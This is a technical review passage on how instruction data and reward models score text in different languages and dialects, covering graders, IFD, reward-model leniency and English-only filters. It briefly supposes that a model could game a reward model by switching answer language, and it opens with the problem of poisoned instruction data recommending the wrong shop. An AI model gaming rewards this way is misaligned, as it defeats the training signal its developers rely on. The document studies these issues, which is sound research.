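Even with good labels and plenty of data, none of the eight measurements is designed to detect a fluent answer that recommends the wrong shop. Fitting the filter separately for each language makes it fairer to small languages but not much better at finding poison. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest checking content instead, using written rules for each task, such as that a summary of a product review shouldn't recommend other products. A language model would flag violations for a person to judge. Such rules can apply in any language that both the model and the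 person can read.

For a language with 300 examples, a developer could pay a fluent speaker to read them all. That would take a day or two, and no example would have to be deleted just for being unusual. Reading all 9,690 English examples would be harder, but reading costs the least in the languages where a statistical detector has the least data.

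## Choosing instruction data by difficulty and by grade

Many developers of instruction data score every example and keep only the best 5% to 20%, whereas an outlier filter discards only a few examples. Large instruction datasets often contain many wrong or trivial answers, and a small, well-chosen part can train a better model for less money. For a language with few examples, the outcome depends heavily on how those examples are scored.

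Instruction datasets usually contain little non-English data to begin with. *M-DaQ* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the multilingual share of Llama 3's instruction data at 3.01%, citing Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Besides English, Llama 3 officially supports German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, none of which falls below the 0.1% line. If those seven languages shared 3.01% of a million examples equally, each would have about 4,300. A selector that kept 18% of the examples in every language would leave each of the seven with about 770, while one that kept 18% in English but 2% in the others would leave each with 86.

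### Grades from a language model

The simplest way to select instruction data is to have an LLM grade each example. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 English examples with answers from an older OpenAI model. They showed ChatGPT each request with its answer, asked it to grade accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) graded 4.5 or higher.

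The team trained LLaMA models, an earlier generation of Meta's Llama, on the full and the selected data. With GPT-4 as judge, the models trained on the selected data gave better answers than the full-data models on all four sets of test requests. They also beat models trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people compared 160 pairs of answers and preferred the selected-data model in 63 cases and the full-data model in 33, with 64 ties. But on the MMLU exam questions, the smaller model scored 38.8% when trained on the selected data and 40.9% when trained on the full data.

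Lowering the cut-off from 4.5 to 4.0 raised the share of examples kept from 18% to 75%, or about 39,000. Alpaca is in English, so the experiment can't show how ChatGPT grades other languages. But if ChatGPT graded equally good answers in another language half a point lower, a cut-off of 4.0 would keep 18% of them and 75% of the English ones. If it graded them higher, the filter would favour the other language instead. The discussion of reward models below covers the evidence on whether LLM judges have such biases.

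A developer can try to avoid the problem by having the judge grade everything in English. Indurthi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this for Telugu, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish in *Improving Multilingual Instruction Finetuning via Linguistically Natural and Diverse Datasets*. They took about a million passages in each language, mostly from the web, and translated them into English. For each passage, Llama 3 wrote an English request that the passage could answer, then graded the pair. The team translated the requests that passed back into the original language and paired them with the original passages, so the model learned to write natural Telugu, for example, rather than Telugu translated from English.

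The final dataset has about 524,000 pairs in Telugu, 531,000 in Japanese, 558,000 in Spanish and 570,000 in Hindi. Telugu, which the paper classes as low-resource, kept nearly as many pairs as Spanish. The counts show no large penalty for Telugu, but they also reflect a filter on translation quality, so they don't isolate the judge's effect.

Summaries in the four languages improved as Indurthi and colleagues raised the minimum grade from 1 to 3, but got worse above 3. The team attributes the decline to the shrinking dataset.

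### Difficulty relative to the answer alone

Another popular selector, the instruction-following difficulty score (IFD), measures how much a request helps a model predict the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *From Quantity to Quality*. For a request Q and an answer A,

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

where L(A | Q) is the model's average loss per token on the answer when it sees the request first, and L(A) is its average loss on the answer alone. A low score means that the request makes the answer much easier to predict, so the model already knows how to follow it. A score just under 1 means that the request hardly helps, which the method takes as a sign that the model has more to learn. Above 1, the request makes the answer harder to predict, and Li and colleagues drop the example because the two probably don't belong together. They then keep the examples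 with the highest scores under 1.

Before scoring, they trained the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it some experience of following instructions. A LLaMA model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat one trained on all of it. On 100 requests, a human panel preferred the top-5% model's answer 49 times and the full-data model's 26 times. As with AlpaGasus, however, the model trained on less data had lower MMLU accuracy, 36.5% compared with 41.7%. A model trained on the lowest-scoring examples did worse than one trained on random examples.

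IFD divides one loss by the other because some answers are hard to predict whatever the request. For the same reason, it should partly cancel the difficulty of a language. A model that knows little Yoruba will have a high loss on a Yoruba answer in both the numerator and the denominator. The number of tokens also cancels, since both losses are averaged over the same tokens, so IFD avoids the tokenizer problem that makes perplexities hard to compare.

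The formula can also be written as

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=1-\frac{L(A)-L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

The fraction is the share of the loss that the request removes. A language's difficulty cancels completely only if requests remove the same share in that language as in English, but a request removes little of the loss if the model can't interpret it.

The hypothetical losses below show how much this matters. The last column gives a variant of the score that divides perplexities instead of losses.

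| Example | Loss without request | Loss with request | IFD from losses | IFD from perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Yoruba, request removes the same share of the loss | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Yoruba, request removes the same amount of loss | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Yoruba, scorer barely reads the language | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

What happens to the last example depends on the selection rule. In a data-selection competition, Zhao and Fang (2024) kept only examples with an IFD between 0.2 and 0.9, as they explain in *Technical Report*. They treated higher scores as a sign of anomalous data. Under that rule, the English example at 0.60 stays and the Yoruba one at 0.95 goes, however good its answer is. (Their own data contained no Yoruba by that stage, because they had already removed everything except English and Chinese.)

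The original rule instead drops scores of 1 or more and favours high scores below that, as does *T-SHIRT* (2025). A score of 0.95 therefore ranks ahead of 0.60, and Yoruba examples could fill much of the selection. But a scorer that can't read Yoruba will give nearly the same score to a good answer and to an answer to some other question, so the rule would keep a lot of Yoruba without choosing the better examples.

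### A small English model as the scorer

Scoring a large dataset with a large model is slow. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the scorer with GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters that OpenAI trained mainly on English. This made scoring about 20 times faster. On three instruction datasets, the rank correlation between GPT-2's IFD scores and those of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 0.68, 0.79 and 0.80. The rankings matched less closely at the top, where only 24% to 42% of GPT-2's top 5% was also in Llama 2's top 5%. Even so, models trained on GPT-2's top 5% of the two Alpaca datasets beat models trained on all the data.

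Li and colleagues conclude that examples difficult for one model are probably difficult for others. They tested this only on English datasets, where GPT-2 and Llama 2 can both read the requests. GPT-2 would be a much worse stand-in for a multilingual model on Yoruba data.

The paper also computes IFD from perplexities, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) still does. This version equals e raised to the power L(A | Q) − L(A), so it depends on how much loss per token the request removes. In the table, the English example scores 0.45 and the hard Yoruba one 0.82, so both would pass an upper cut-off of 0.9. Anyone who reuses a published cut-off needs to know which version it was set for.

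With perplexities, a fixed extra loss per token cancels exactly, but the number of tokens no longer does. Suppose that a request lowers the total loss on a ten-token English answer by 8 nats, or 0.8 per token, which gives a score of 0.45. If the tokenizer splits the translated answer into 30 tokens, the same 8-nat reduction is only 0.27 per token, and the score rises to 0.77. GPT-2 builds its tokens from bytes, so it splits Khmer into a very large number of them, and its scores for Khmer would probably be close to 1. A cut-off of 0.9 could therefore remove nearly all the Khmer examples, while the rule that favours high scores could keep too many.

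These failures are predictions, since no published study appears to report IFD scores by language. The nearest evidence is *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues, 2026), which used IFD to choose training data for Thai–English translation. The researchers scored 17.85 million records with Qwen3.5-4B, a small multilingual model from Alibaba, after training it briefly on about 41,000 of them. They dropped records that scored 1 or more and kept the top tenth of the rest, or 1.75 million.

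Those figures imply that only about 2% of the records scored 1 or more. Since each sentence pair appears in both directions, half of the records have Thai answers, and at most about 4% of those can have scored that high. So nearly every request helped the scorer at least a little. But Thai is a medium-resource language, and translation is an easy case because the request contains the full meaning of the answer.

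The selection helped on test sentences drawn mostly from the same sources, where the final model had a 58% win rate against one built from random records (50% would be a tie). On two outside benchmarks, it scored 0.2 and 0.3 points lower than that model. Chay-intr and colleagues don't compare scores between the two directions, although their data would suit such a test well because the same sentences appear once with a Thai answer and once with an English one.

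### Selectors built for many languages

Data selection methods that work in English may do no better than random choice on a multilingual dataset. In *LangGPS*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing methods on 97,696 examples in 31 languages from the Aya dataset. Some chose examples by features such as quality and diversity, and two by their resemblance to particular target tasks. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on selections of 1%, 3% and 5% of the data and tested them on six benchmarks covering 22 languages. Averaged over the benchmarks, three of the seven methods beat random choice on the Llama model, and none did on Qwen.

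Ye and colleagues suspected that the selectors were ignoring how well the model tells languages apart. Their method, LangGPS, runs the model on each example and takes its internal representation of the last token. It then computes

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the example's average distance to the other examples in its own language, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other language. A score near 1 means that the example lies well inside its own language's cluster. A negative score means that it is closer to another language. LangGPS keeps the highest-scoring share within each language, then applies an ordinary selector to what remains.

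The benefit of adding the first step depended on the model. The paper reports each result as an average percentage change from reference scores. On Llama, the first step improved random choice from −6.4% to −2.2%, and the best existing selector from +4.9% to +6.4%. Much of the improvement in random choice came from a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where the score rose from 55.4 to 64.6. On Qwen, random choice improved only from +4.2% to +4.3%. The paper reports that low-resource languages benefited most.

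The first step could also catch wrong labels. If most of the examples labelled Yoruba really were Yoruba, an English example with that label would probably lie near the English cluster and score badly. But this step may also discard useful text, because Ye and colleagues found signs that examples lying between languages help a model connect them.

Zhao and colleagues instead trained a scorer on the judgements of people who know each language. They started from Alpaca translated into 18 languages, in which experts had revised about 2,300 answers per language. The original answers contained errors from the English source, clumsy machine translation and content that didn't suit the local culture. The scorer turns the request, the revised answer and the original answer into vectors v_i, v_p and v_n, and its training minimises

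$$\max\left(\lVert v_i-v_p\rVert-\lVert v_i-v_n\rVert+\epsilon,\;0\right)$$

This pulls the revised answer closer to the request than the original answer is, by at least a margin ε. The revised answers also tended to be more thorough, so the scorer may reward thoroughness as well as good Tagalog or Greek.

M-DaQ takes the examples with the highest scores. It then adds the best example from each topic cluster not yet covered, one for every six chosen on score alone. M-DaQ compared Llama 3 8B trained on this selection with the same model trained on the full, unfiltered data. An LLM judge gave the M-DaQ model win rates of 60.2%, 62.6% and 62.9% on three tests, averaged over the 18 languages. Gains were larger in lower-resource languages such as Tagalog and Malay than in Dutch or Polish.

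These win rates count ties as wins, so they are less impressive than they look. Two equally good models that tied on a fifth of the requests would each have a win rate of 60%. Human experts gave the M-DaQ model much higher win rates, averaging 78% to 85% on the three tests, but they judged only Japanese, Korean, Russian, Portuguese, Greek and French. Only the LLM judge assessed Tagalog and Malay, where the gains were larger. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a random selection of the same size, so it's unclear how much the scorer contributed.

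A selector can remove 98% of a dataset without hurting a model's performance in a language, as long as it leaves some good examples in that language. In eight languages, a model trained on 1,000 examples chosen by M-DaQ did better than one trained on all 52,000, whose average win rate was 6.2% lower. Experiments described below vary the number of examples in a language and show more directly how few are enough.

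Zhao and colleagues take the result as evidence that a few thousand well-chosen examples are enough. But a model trained on 10,000 examples from the same selector did worst of the three, with a win rate 10.1% below the 1,000-example model's. If the scorer reliably found better data, its best 10,000 examples should have beaten the unfiltered 52,000.

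## Reward models: worse ranking, higher scores

AlpaGasus got its grades by prompting a general chat model, but many developers use a reward model instead. Reward models learn mostly from English preference data, and they rank answers less accurately in other languages. Yet when Zhou and colleagues scored the same answers in 23 languages, answers in the languages with less text tended to get higher scores than those in English.

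### How a reward model learns its scores

The training data is a list of prompts, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log P over all the pairs, which pushes each preferred answer's score up relative to that of the rejected answer.

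The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. If the network added 5 to the score of every answer to a Hindi prompt, the loss would not change. Training therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, or for each language. This is true even of multilingual preference data, as long as the two answers in a pair are in the same language. The level of the Hindi scores depends on how the network happens to generalise.

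Developers can generate a few answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and keep the best one as instruction data or the best and worst as a new preference pair. They can also discard every answer that scores below a cut-off, or use the score as the training signal in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write high-scoring answers.

### Ranking answers in other languages

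*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translates RewardBench, an English test of reward models, into 23 languages. Each language has about 2,870 items, and each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A model passes an item if it gives the better answer the higher score.

The translations came from Google Translate. People then checked them and removed items with several errors, as well as items about English rhymes, spelling or grammar. Zhou and colleagues, who reused the dataset, wrongly credit the translations to professional human translators. A bad translation can make a reward model look worse than it is. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower, so some of the gap from English may come from the translations. Probably few items have the wrong answer marked as better, since native speakers agreed with the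 final labels on 94% of a Hindi sample, 95% of an Indonesian one and 98% of a Spanish one.

The ten best models were about 6 points less accurate than in English on ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety, and about 2 points less accurate on reasoning. LLM judges lost an average of 3 points overall, while models trained to output a score lost more than 8. Implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more probable it became during preference tuning, also lost more than 8.

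The gaps between languages also varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 82% in Persian and 85% in French. Tülu 2, an implicit reward model, ranged from 74% in German to 58% in Persian, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

None of these languages falls below the 0.1% line. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) covers 18 languages, including some with less data, such as Swahili, Basque and Galician. Twelve reward models and LLM judges averaged 68.9% accuracy. In low-resource languages, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on language puzzles, such as finding rhymes, and 18.4% lower on safety.

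Accuracy on reasoning was higher in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because a language model wrote the wrong answers, and its mistakes in those languages were easier to spot. Most of the benchmark has different items in each language, so differences in accuracy between languages partly reflect the items.

One part of MM-Eval does use the same content in all of its 122 languages. The better answer is a coherent reading-comprehension exercise, and the worse one mixes passages, questions and answer choices from different exercises. Son and colleagues found that as the amount of text in a language fell, two LLM judges and a reward model scored good answers lower and bad answers higher, narrowing the gap between them.

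They summarised this by dividing each language's gap between good and bad answers by the largest gap in any language. The average was 0.85 for GPT-4, 0.59 for the judge Prometheus 2 and 0.56 for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama. Prometheus 2's written comments showed one likely cause. In low-resource languages, it often criticised good answers for flaws they didn't have and praised bad ones for nonexistent strengths.

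When the gap between the scores of good and bad answers is small, random errors reverse the ranking more often. The scores also move relative to a cut-off, but in opposite directions for good and bad answers, whereas a uniform shift would move them all in the same direction. A later version of *MM-Eval* adds tests of the scores and finds that they are unfair and inconsistent in lower-resource languages.

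### English preference data or multilingual data

Training a reward model on the target language can make its rankings less accurate. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained separate reward models on each version, starting from two small multilingual models, and tested them on translations of RewardBench.

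The reward models trained on English had the higher average in all four languages. The table shows their lead in percentage points. The averages that leave out reasoning were calculated from the published scores.

| Test language | Llama, all categories | Llama, without reasoning | Qwen, all categories | Qwen, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
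| Korean | +4.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 |

The reasoning category accounts for much of the English-trained models' lead in Korean and all of it in Chinese. On ordinary chat in Chinese, they were 11 and 14 points worse than the Chinese-trained models. The reasoning category includes a lot of program code, which machine translation easily breaks, so the translated training data may have been especially poor there.

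Hong and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that training on English changed the models' internal representations of text less than training on the other languages did, which would preserve more of what the models had already learned about other languages. Because they compared original English data with translations of it, the experiment doesn't show that English data is better than preferences collected from Korean speakers. It also includes no low-resource language.

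The English-trained reward models were also useful for training language models. Hong and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The model did better when the answers were scored by the English-trained reward model than by the target-language one in three languages, and equally well in Chinese.

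In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained LLM judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter version with the Qwen3 model it started from and with R3, a similar judge trained only on English.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 88.5% | 84.3% | 89.7% |
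| R3 | 88.1% | 84.0% | 91.0% |
| mR3 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 90.8% |

The multilingual judge did better than the English-trained one on both multilingual tests and about as well in English. But R3 had only about 4,000 training examples at this size, so the extra data may explain the improvement as much as the extra languages. English also remained the best language for the judge's instructions and reasoning, even when the answers were in another language.

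The untrained Qwen3's accuracy on M-RewardBench is only about a point below its accuracy in English, a smaller gap than most of the 2024 models had. Poor ranking is becoming a minor problem for languages with a reasonable amount of text. None of these three tests checks whether a score of 4 means the same thing in two languages.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues tested this on English and the M-RewardBench translations, using four reward models and four LLM judges, which graded answers from 1 to 5. Each language had 100 answers in each of four categories: chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety. The table shows average scores for some of the languages. The reward models use different scales, so their scores are standardised. Higher numbers mean more generous scoring.

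| Language | LLM judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |

For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less text generally scored higher. Indonesian was an exception. The correlation was weaker for the LLM judges. Their results are also harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues translated the grading instructions along with the answers, so the Hindi instructions, for example, might have led a judge to give higher scores.

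Training for multilingual use didn't prevent the differences. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight models built to judge many languages, had the widest range on chat of the four judges, from 2.59 in Italian to 3.75 in Hindi.

The differences strongly affected which answers passed a cut-off. For each model and category, Zhou and colleagues set a single threshold for all languages at the median score, so about half of all answers passed. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 20 percentage points for reasoning, 34 for chat, 37 for safety and 43 for difficult chat. With 100 answers per language, chance alone would produce some gap, but probably not one this large.

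On safety, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which agreed with that premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The model still scored the better answer higher in both languages, so a pairwise accuracy test would not have detected the problem.

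Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on safety and difficult chat. Correlations with Common Crawl share ranged from −0.58 to −0.73, and acceptance gaps ranged from 14 to 33 points.

The lowest-resource languages tested, Hindi and Hebrew, are medium-resource, so the trend may not continue to lower-resource languages such as Yoruba or Khmer. A reward model that processes a language very poorly might give every answer in it a similar score, and the training objective doesn't determine whether that score would be high or low.

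### Why the scores might be higher

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a scorer is more lenient when it is less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty by the total surprise of each answer. Languages with more surprising answers got higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.67 for individual reward models. Other measures of uncertainty, such as how much a judge's verdicts varied when it graded the same answer five times, gave similar results.

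But within a language, the more surprising answers often didn't score higher, as they should if uncertainty itself raised scores. On difficult chat, surprising answers scored higher in all 23 languages with one reward model and lower in all 23 with another. Even after the team accounted for surprise, language helped predict the score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and category. Uncertainty may be part of the cause, but the experiments don't establish that it is.

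The choice of answers may also explain the higher scores. Zhou and colleagues analysed scores for only the worse answer from each pair, because those scores were more spread out. A reward model that has learned to recognise bad answers mainly in English may miss some of their faults in Hebrew and so score them too high. This would fit with the MM-Eval results, where bad answers scored higher in low-resource languages and good ones scored lower.

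Some accuracy figures support this explanation. The reward model URM gave Hebrew some of its highest scores on chat, yet it ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly, compared with 97% in English. It probably failed to detect what was wrong with the bad answers. In other cases, the ranking stayed accurate. BTRM scored bad chat answers higher in Arabic than in English but still ranked 97% of the Arabic pairs correctly, so it probably scored the good Arabic answers higher too. Scoring the better answers in all 23 languages would show how common each pattern is.

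### What each fault does to the data

A made-up example shows why it matters which pattern applies. Suppose a reward model gives bad English answers an average score of −2 and good ones +2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. In language A, every score is 1 point higher than in English. In language B, bad answers average −1 and good ones +1, with the same standard deviation.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
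|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer scores above a bad one | 92% | 92% | 76% |
| Only good answer out of four scores highest | 82% | 82% | 55% |
| Good answers above a cut-off of 0 | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| Bad answers above a cut-off of 0 | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Good answers above a cut-off of 1 | 69% | 84% | 50% |
| Bad answers above a cut-off of 1 | 7% | 16% | 16% |

A developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers to each prompt has no problem in language A but often gets a bad answer in language B.

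With a cut-off of 0, bad answers pass twice as often in languages A and B as in English. Raising the cut-off to 1 in language A gives the same acceptance rates as English has at 0. In language B, the same change also lowers the share of bad answers that pass to 16%, but it rejects half of the good ones. Someone who measured only bad answers couldn't tell the two languages apart and would raise the cut-off in both.

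This limits what can be concluded from Zhou and colleagues' correction. They shifted the scores in each language so that their average matched the overall average, which is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language. The average acceptance gap fell from 33.4 points to 11.6, and the reduction averaged 60.9% across the 16 tests. Some of the remaining gap arose because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others.

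The correction made acceptance rates for bad answers more equal across languages, but the team didn't check how many good answers it would reject. It also relied on having the same answers in every language; offsets calculated from ordinary data would remove real differences in quality too. Like any per-language threshold, the correction needs accurate language labels.

For instruction data, the size of the shift matters as much as its direction. The LLM judges' averages differed by about half a point between Hindi and Italian. In AlpaGasus, lowering the cut-off by that much roughly quadrupled the number of examples kept. The two cases use different scales and data, but a similar shift could easily change a dataset's mix of languages.

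In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on how the method uses the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model write several answers to a prompt, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Like the percentiles in *Apertus*, this removes a uniform shift in scores if all the answers are in the same language, but it doesn't correct bad ranking.

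Reward models mostly score bad answers higher in the 23 languages tested than in English, so it is wrong to say in general that they mark other languages down. MM-Eval suggests that they do mark down good answers in languages with very little text, but this evidence comes from three scorers on one simple task.

### Answers in different languages

A shift in a language's scores no longer cancels out when the answers to one prompt are in different languages. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model might learn to get higher rewards by switching language. Whether this would work, and which language the model would switch to, seems to depend on the scorer.

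*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had LLM judges choose between an English answer and one in the language of the question, for questions in various languages. Aya Expanse 32B almost always chose the English answer, while some other judges almost always chose the one in the question's language. When Zhou and colleagues tested Aya Expanse, it gave Hindi answers higher average grades than English ones. A judge can therefore grade answers in a language generously when it sees them one at a time and still choose English answers in direct comparisons.

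In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) compared four LLM judges on 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. All four judges were most accurate in English, and changing the language reversed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices. But they weren't biased against Chinese itself. When the two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually called a tie, and when they did choose, they chose Chinese more often.

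### Dialect

The evidence on dialect points more towards lower scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, the variety of English that the C4 blocklist removed at higher rates. They used fixed rules to change the grammar and spelling of 1,843 RewardBench items, excluding programming tasks. All 17 models ranked the converted answers less accurately, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

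All 17 reward models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals, by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations depending on the model. When the prompt was in African American Language, the models still tended to favour answers in mainstream English, so training with them could teach a chatbot not to reply in the user's dialect.

However, speakers of the dialect had rated the rule-converted text as only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have been reacting partly to awkward text. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets in African American Language with mainstream English translations. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited because the texts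 weren't answers to anything and the models scored them with an empty prompt.

The loss of accuracy is therefore better supported than a general bias in the scores, although it too was measured only on converted text. The bias, if real, runs in the opposite direction from the results for Hindi and Greek. This may be because a reward model handles English well enough to detect a dialect's grammar and penalize it as incorrect, but can miss real errors in a language it handles less well.

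### Culture

M-RewardBench can't show whether a reward model recognises a good answer to a question about local customs, because its questions come from English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test covering ten cultures, each with its own language. It has 8,576 questions about everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each question, the reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

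The best scorer, a large Qwen3 model, averaged 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues report better results in languages with more resources, but this model scored lower in English (71.5%) than in Thai (79.8%). It scored 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic. The questions differ between cultures, so the English ones may have been harder.

The team also tested what affects the scores, using questions from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts. They changed the cultural fact in an answer, or kept the fact and changed the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, including the change of language. In data selection, a weaker model could score a wrong answer about an Arab custom above a right one because of the language it was written in.

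A reward model's general accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a language model trained with it answered cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models and tested the results on three cultural benchmarks. Reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their scores on CARB, a cultural one, explained more than 60%. GPT-4o helped write CARB's questions and graded two of the three cultural benchmarks, so that agreement may partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences in cultural answers.

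Training can improve these judgements. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter judge to write down what would make an answer suitable in the culture before choosing one. Its accuracy on CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, higher than that of the much larger Qwen3 model. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, its accuracy rose less, from 77.1% to 80.4%.

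## What models lose when non-English data is removed

A model may do worse in Swahili than in English because a filter removed good Swahili text, or because little Swahili text existed. Comparing the model's performance in the two languages doesn't show which is the cause. To find out, researchers have to change the training data, keep everything else the same and measure how the model changes.

### An English-only filter for captioned images

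The clearest test of an English-only filter comes from models that match images with captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP, a Google model of this kind, on three versions of a web dataset. The first contained only images with English captions, as is usual. The second contained images with captions in any language. The third contained the same images as the second, with all captions machine-translated into English. Every model had the same size and tokenizer and was trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs. The team trained three models on each version to measure chance variation.

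A model trained on the translated version handles only English, just like the English-only model, so differences between the two come from the content of the images and captions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects, mostly in Western photos) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding an image's caption) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
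| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street (household items in 63 countries) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE (everyday objects in six world regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Naming the country of a GeoDE photo | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The English filter improves the model's scores on ImageNet and COCO, the two most popular benchmarks, but a developer who tested only on those would miss that the English-only model recognizes fewer of the world's landmarks. For example, it labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. The largest difference is in naming the country, a test that uses only the part of the model that processes images.

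Dollar Street records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the items in homes with under $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated data, the gap was 27.4 points. The filter made the model worse for poor households but explains only about a sixth of the gap.

The translated data didn't help with every smaller language either. On concepts and photos chosen by native speakers, it improved accuracy for Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese, but not for Swahili or Tamil. Even unfiltered data may contain too little from Swahili and Tamil speakers. In a later Google dataset with no language filter, Swahili made up 0.046% of the pairs.

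Further training can undo much of the damage if it lasts long enough. When an English-only model was switched to the translated data for the final third of its training, its landmark accuracy reached 49.2%, about as good as using the translated data throughout. Switching for only the final sixth gave 46.2%. Pouget and colleagues' conclusion that an English-only model can't catch up on cultural tests through later training on global data therefore holds for the shorter period but not the longer one. In the opposite order, a model that switched from the translated data to English data for the final sixth matched the English-only model on ImageNet and stayed about 2 points ahead of it on landmarks.

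### When the scorer prefers English

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* that including non-English data can help even on ImageNet. They used an automatic scorer to rank 128 million captioned images from Common Crawl by how well each caption matched its image, then selected the best matches. Only about a third of the captions were in English, but English captions dominated the top of the ranking. They then translated every caption into English and scored the pool again.

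| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Best original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Same images, captions translated after selection | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Best translated captions | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |

The last two rows separate the scorer's bias from the effect of translation. Both models were trained on English translations, but the second did better because its data was selected by scoring the translations rather than the original captions. The original scores had therefore excluded useful images because of the language of their captions.

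The English-only model came last on both tests, whereas the one in Pouget and colleagues' experiment had the best ImageNet score. Pool size may explain the difference. Google's dataset was so large that plenty of images remained after filtering for English, while the same filter left few good ones here.

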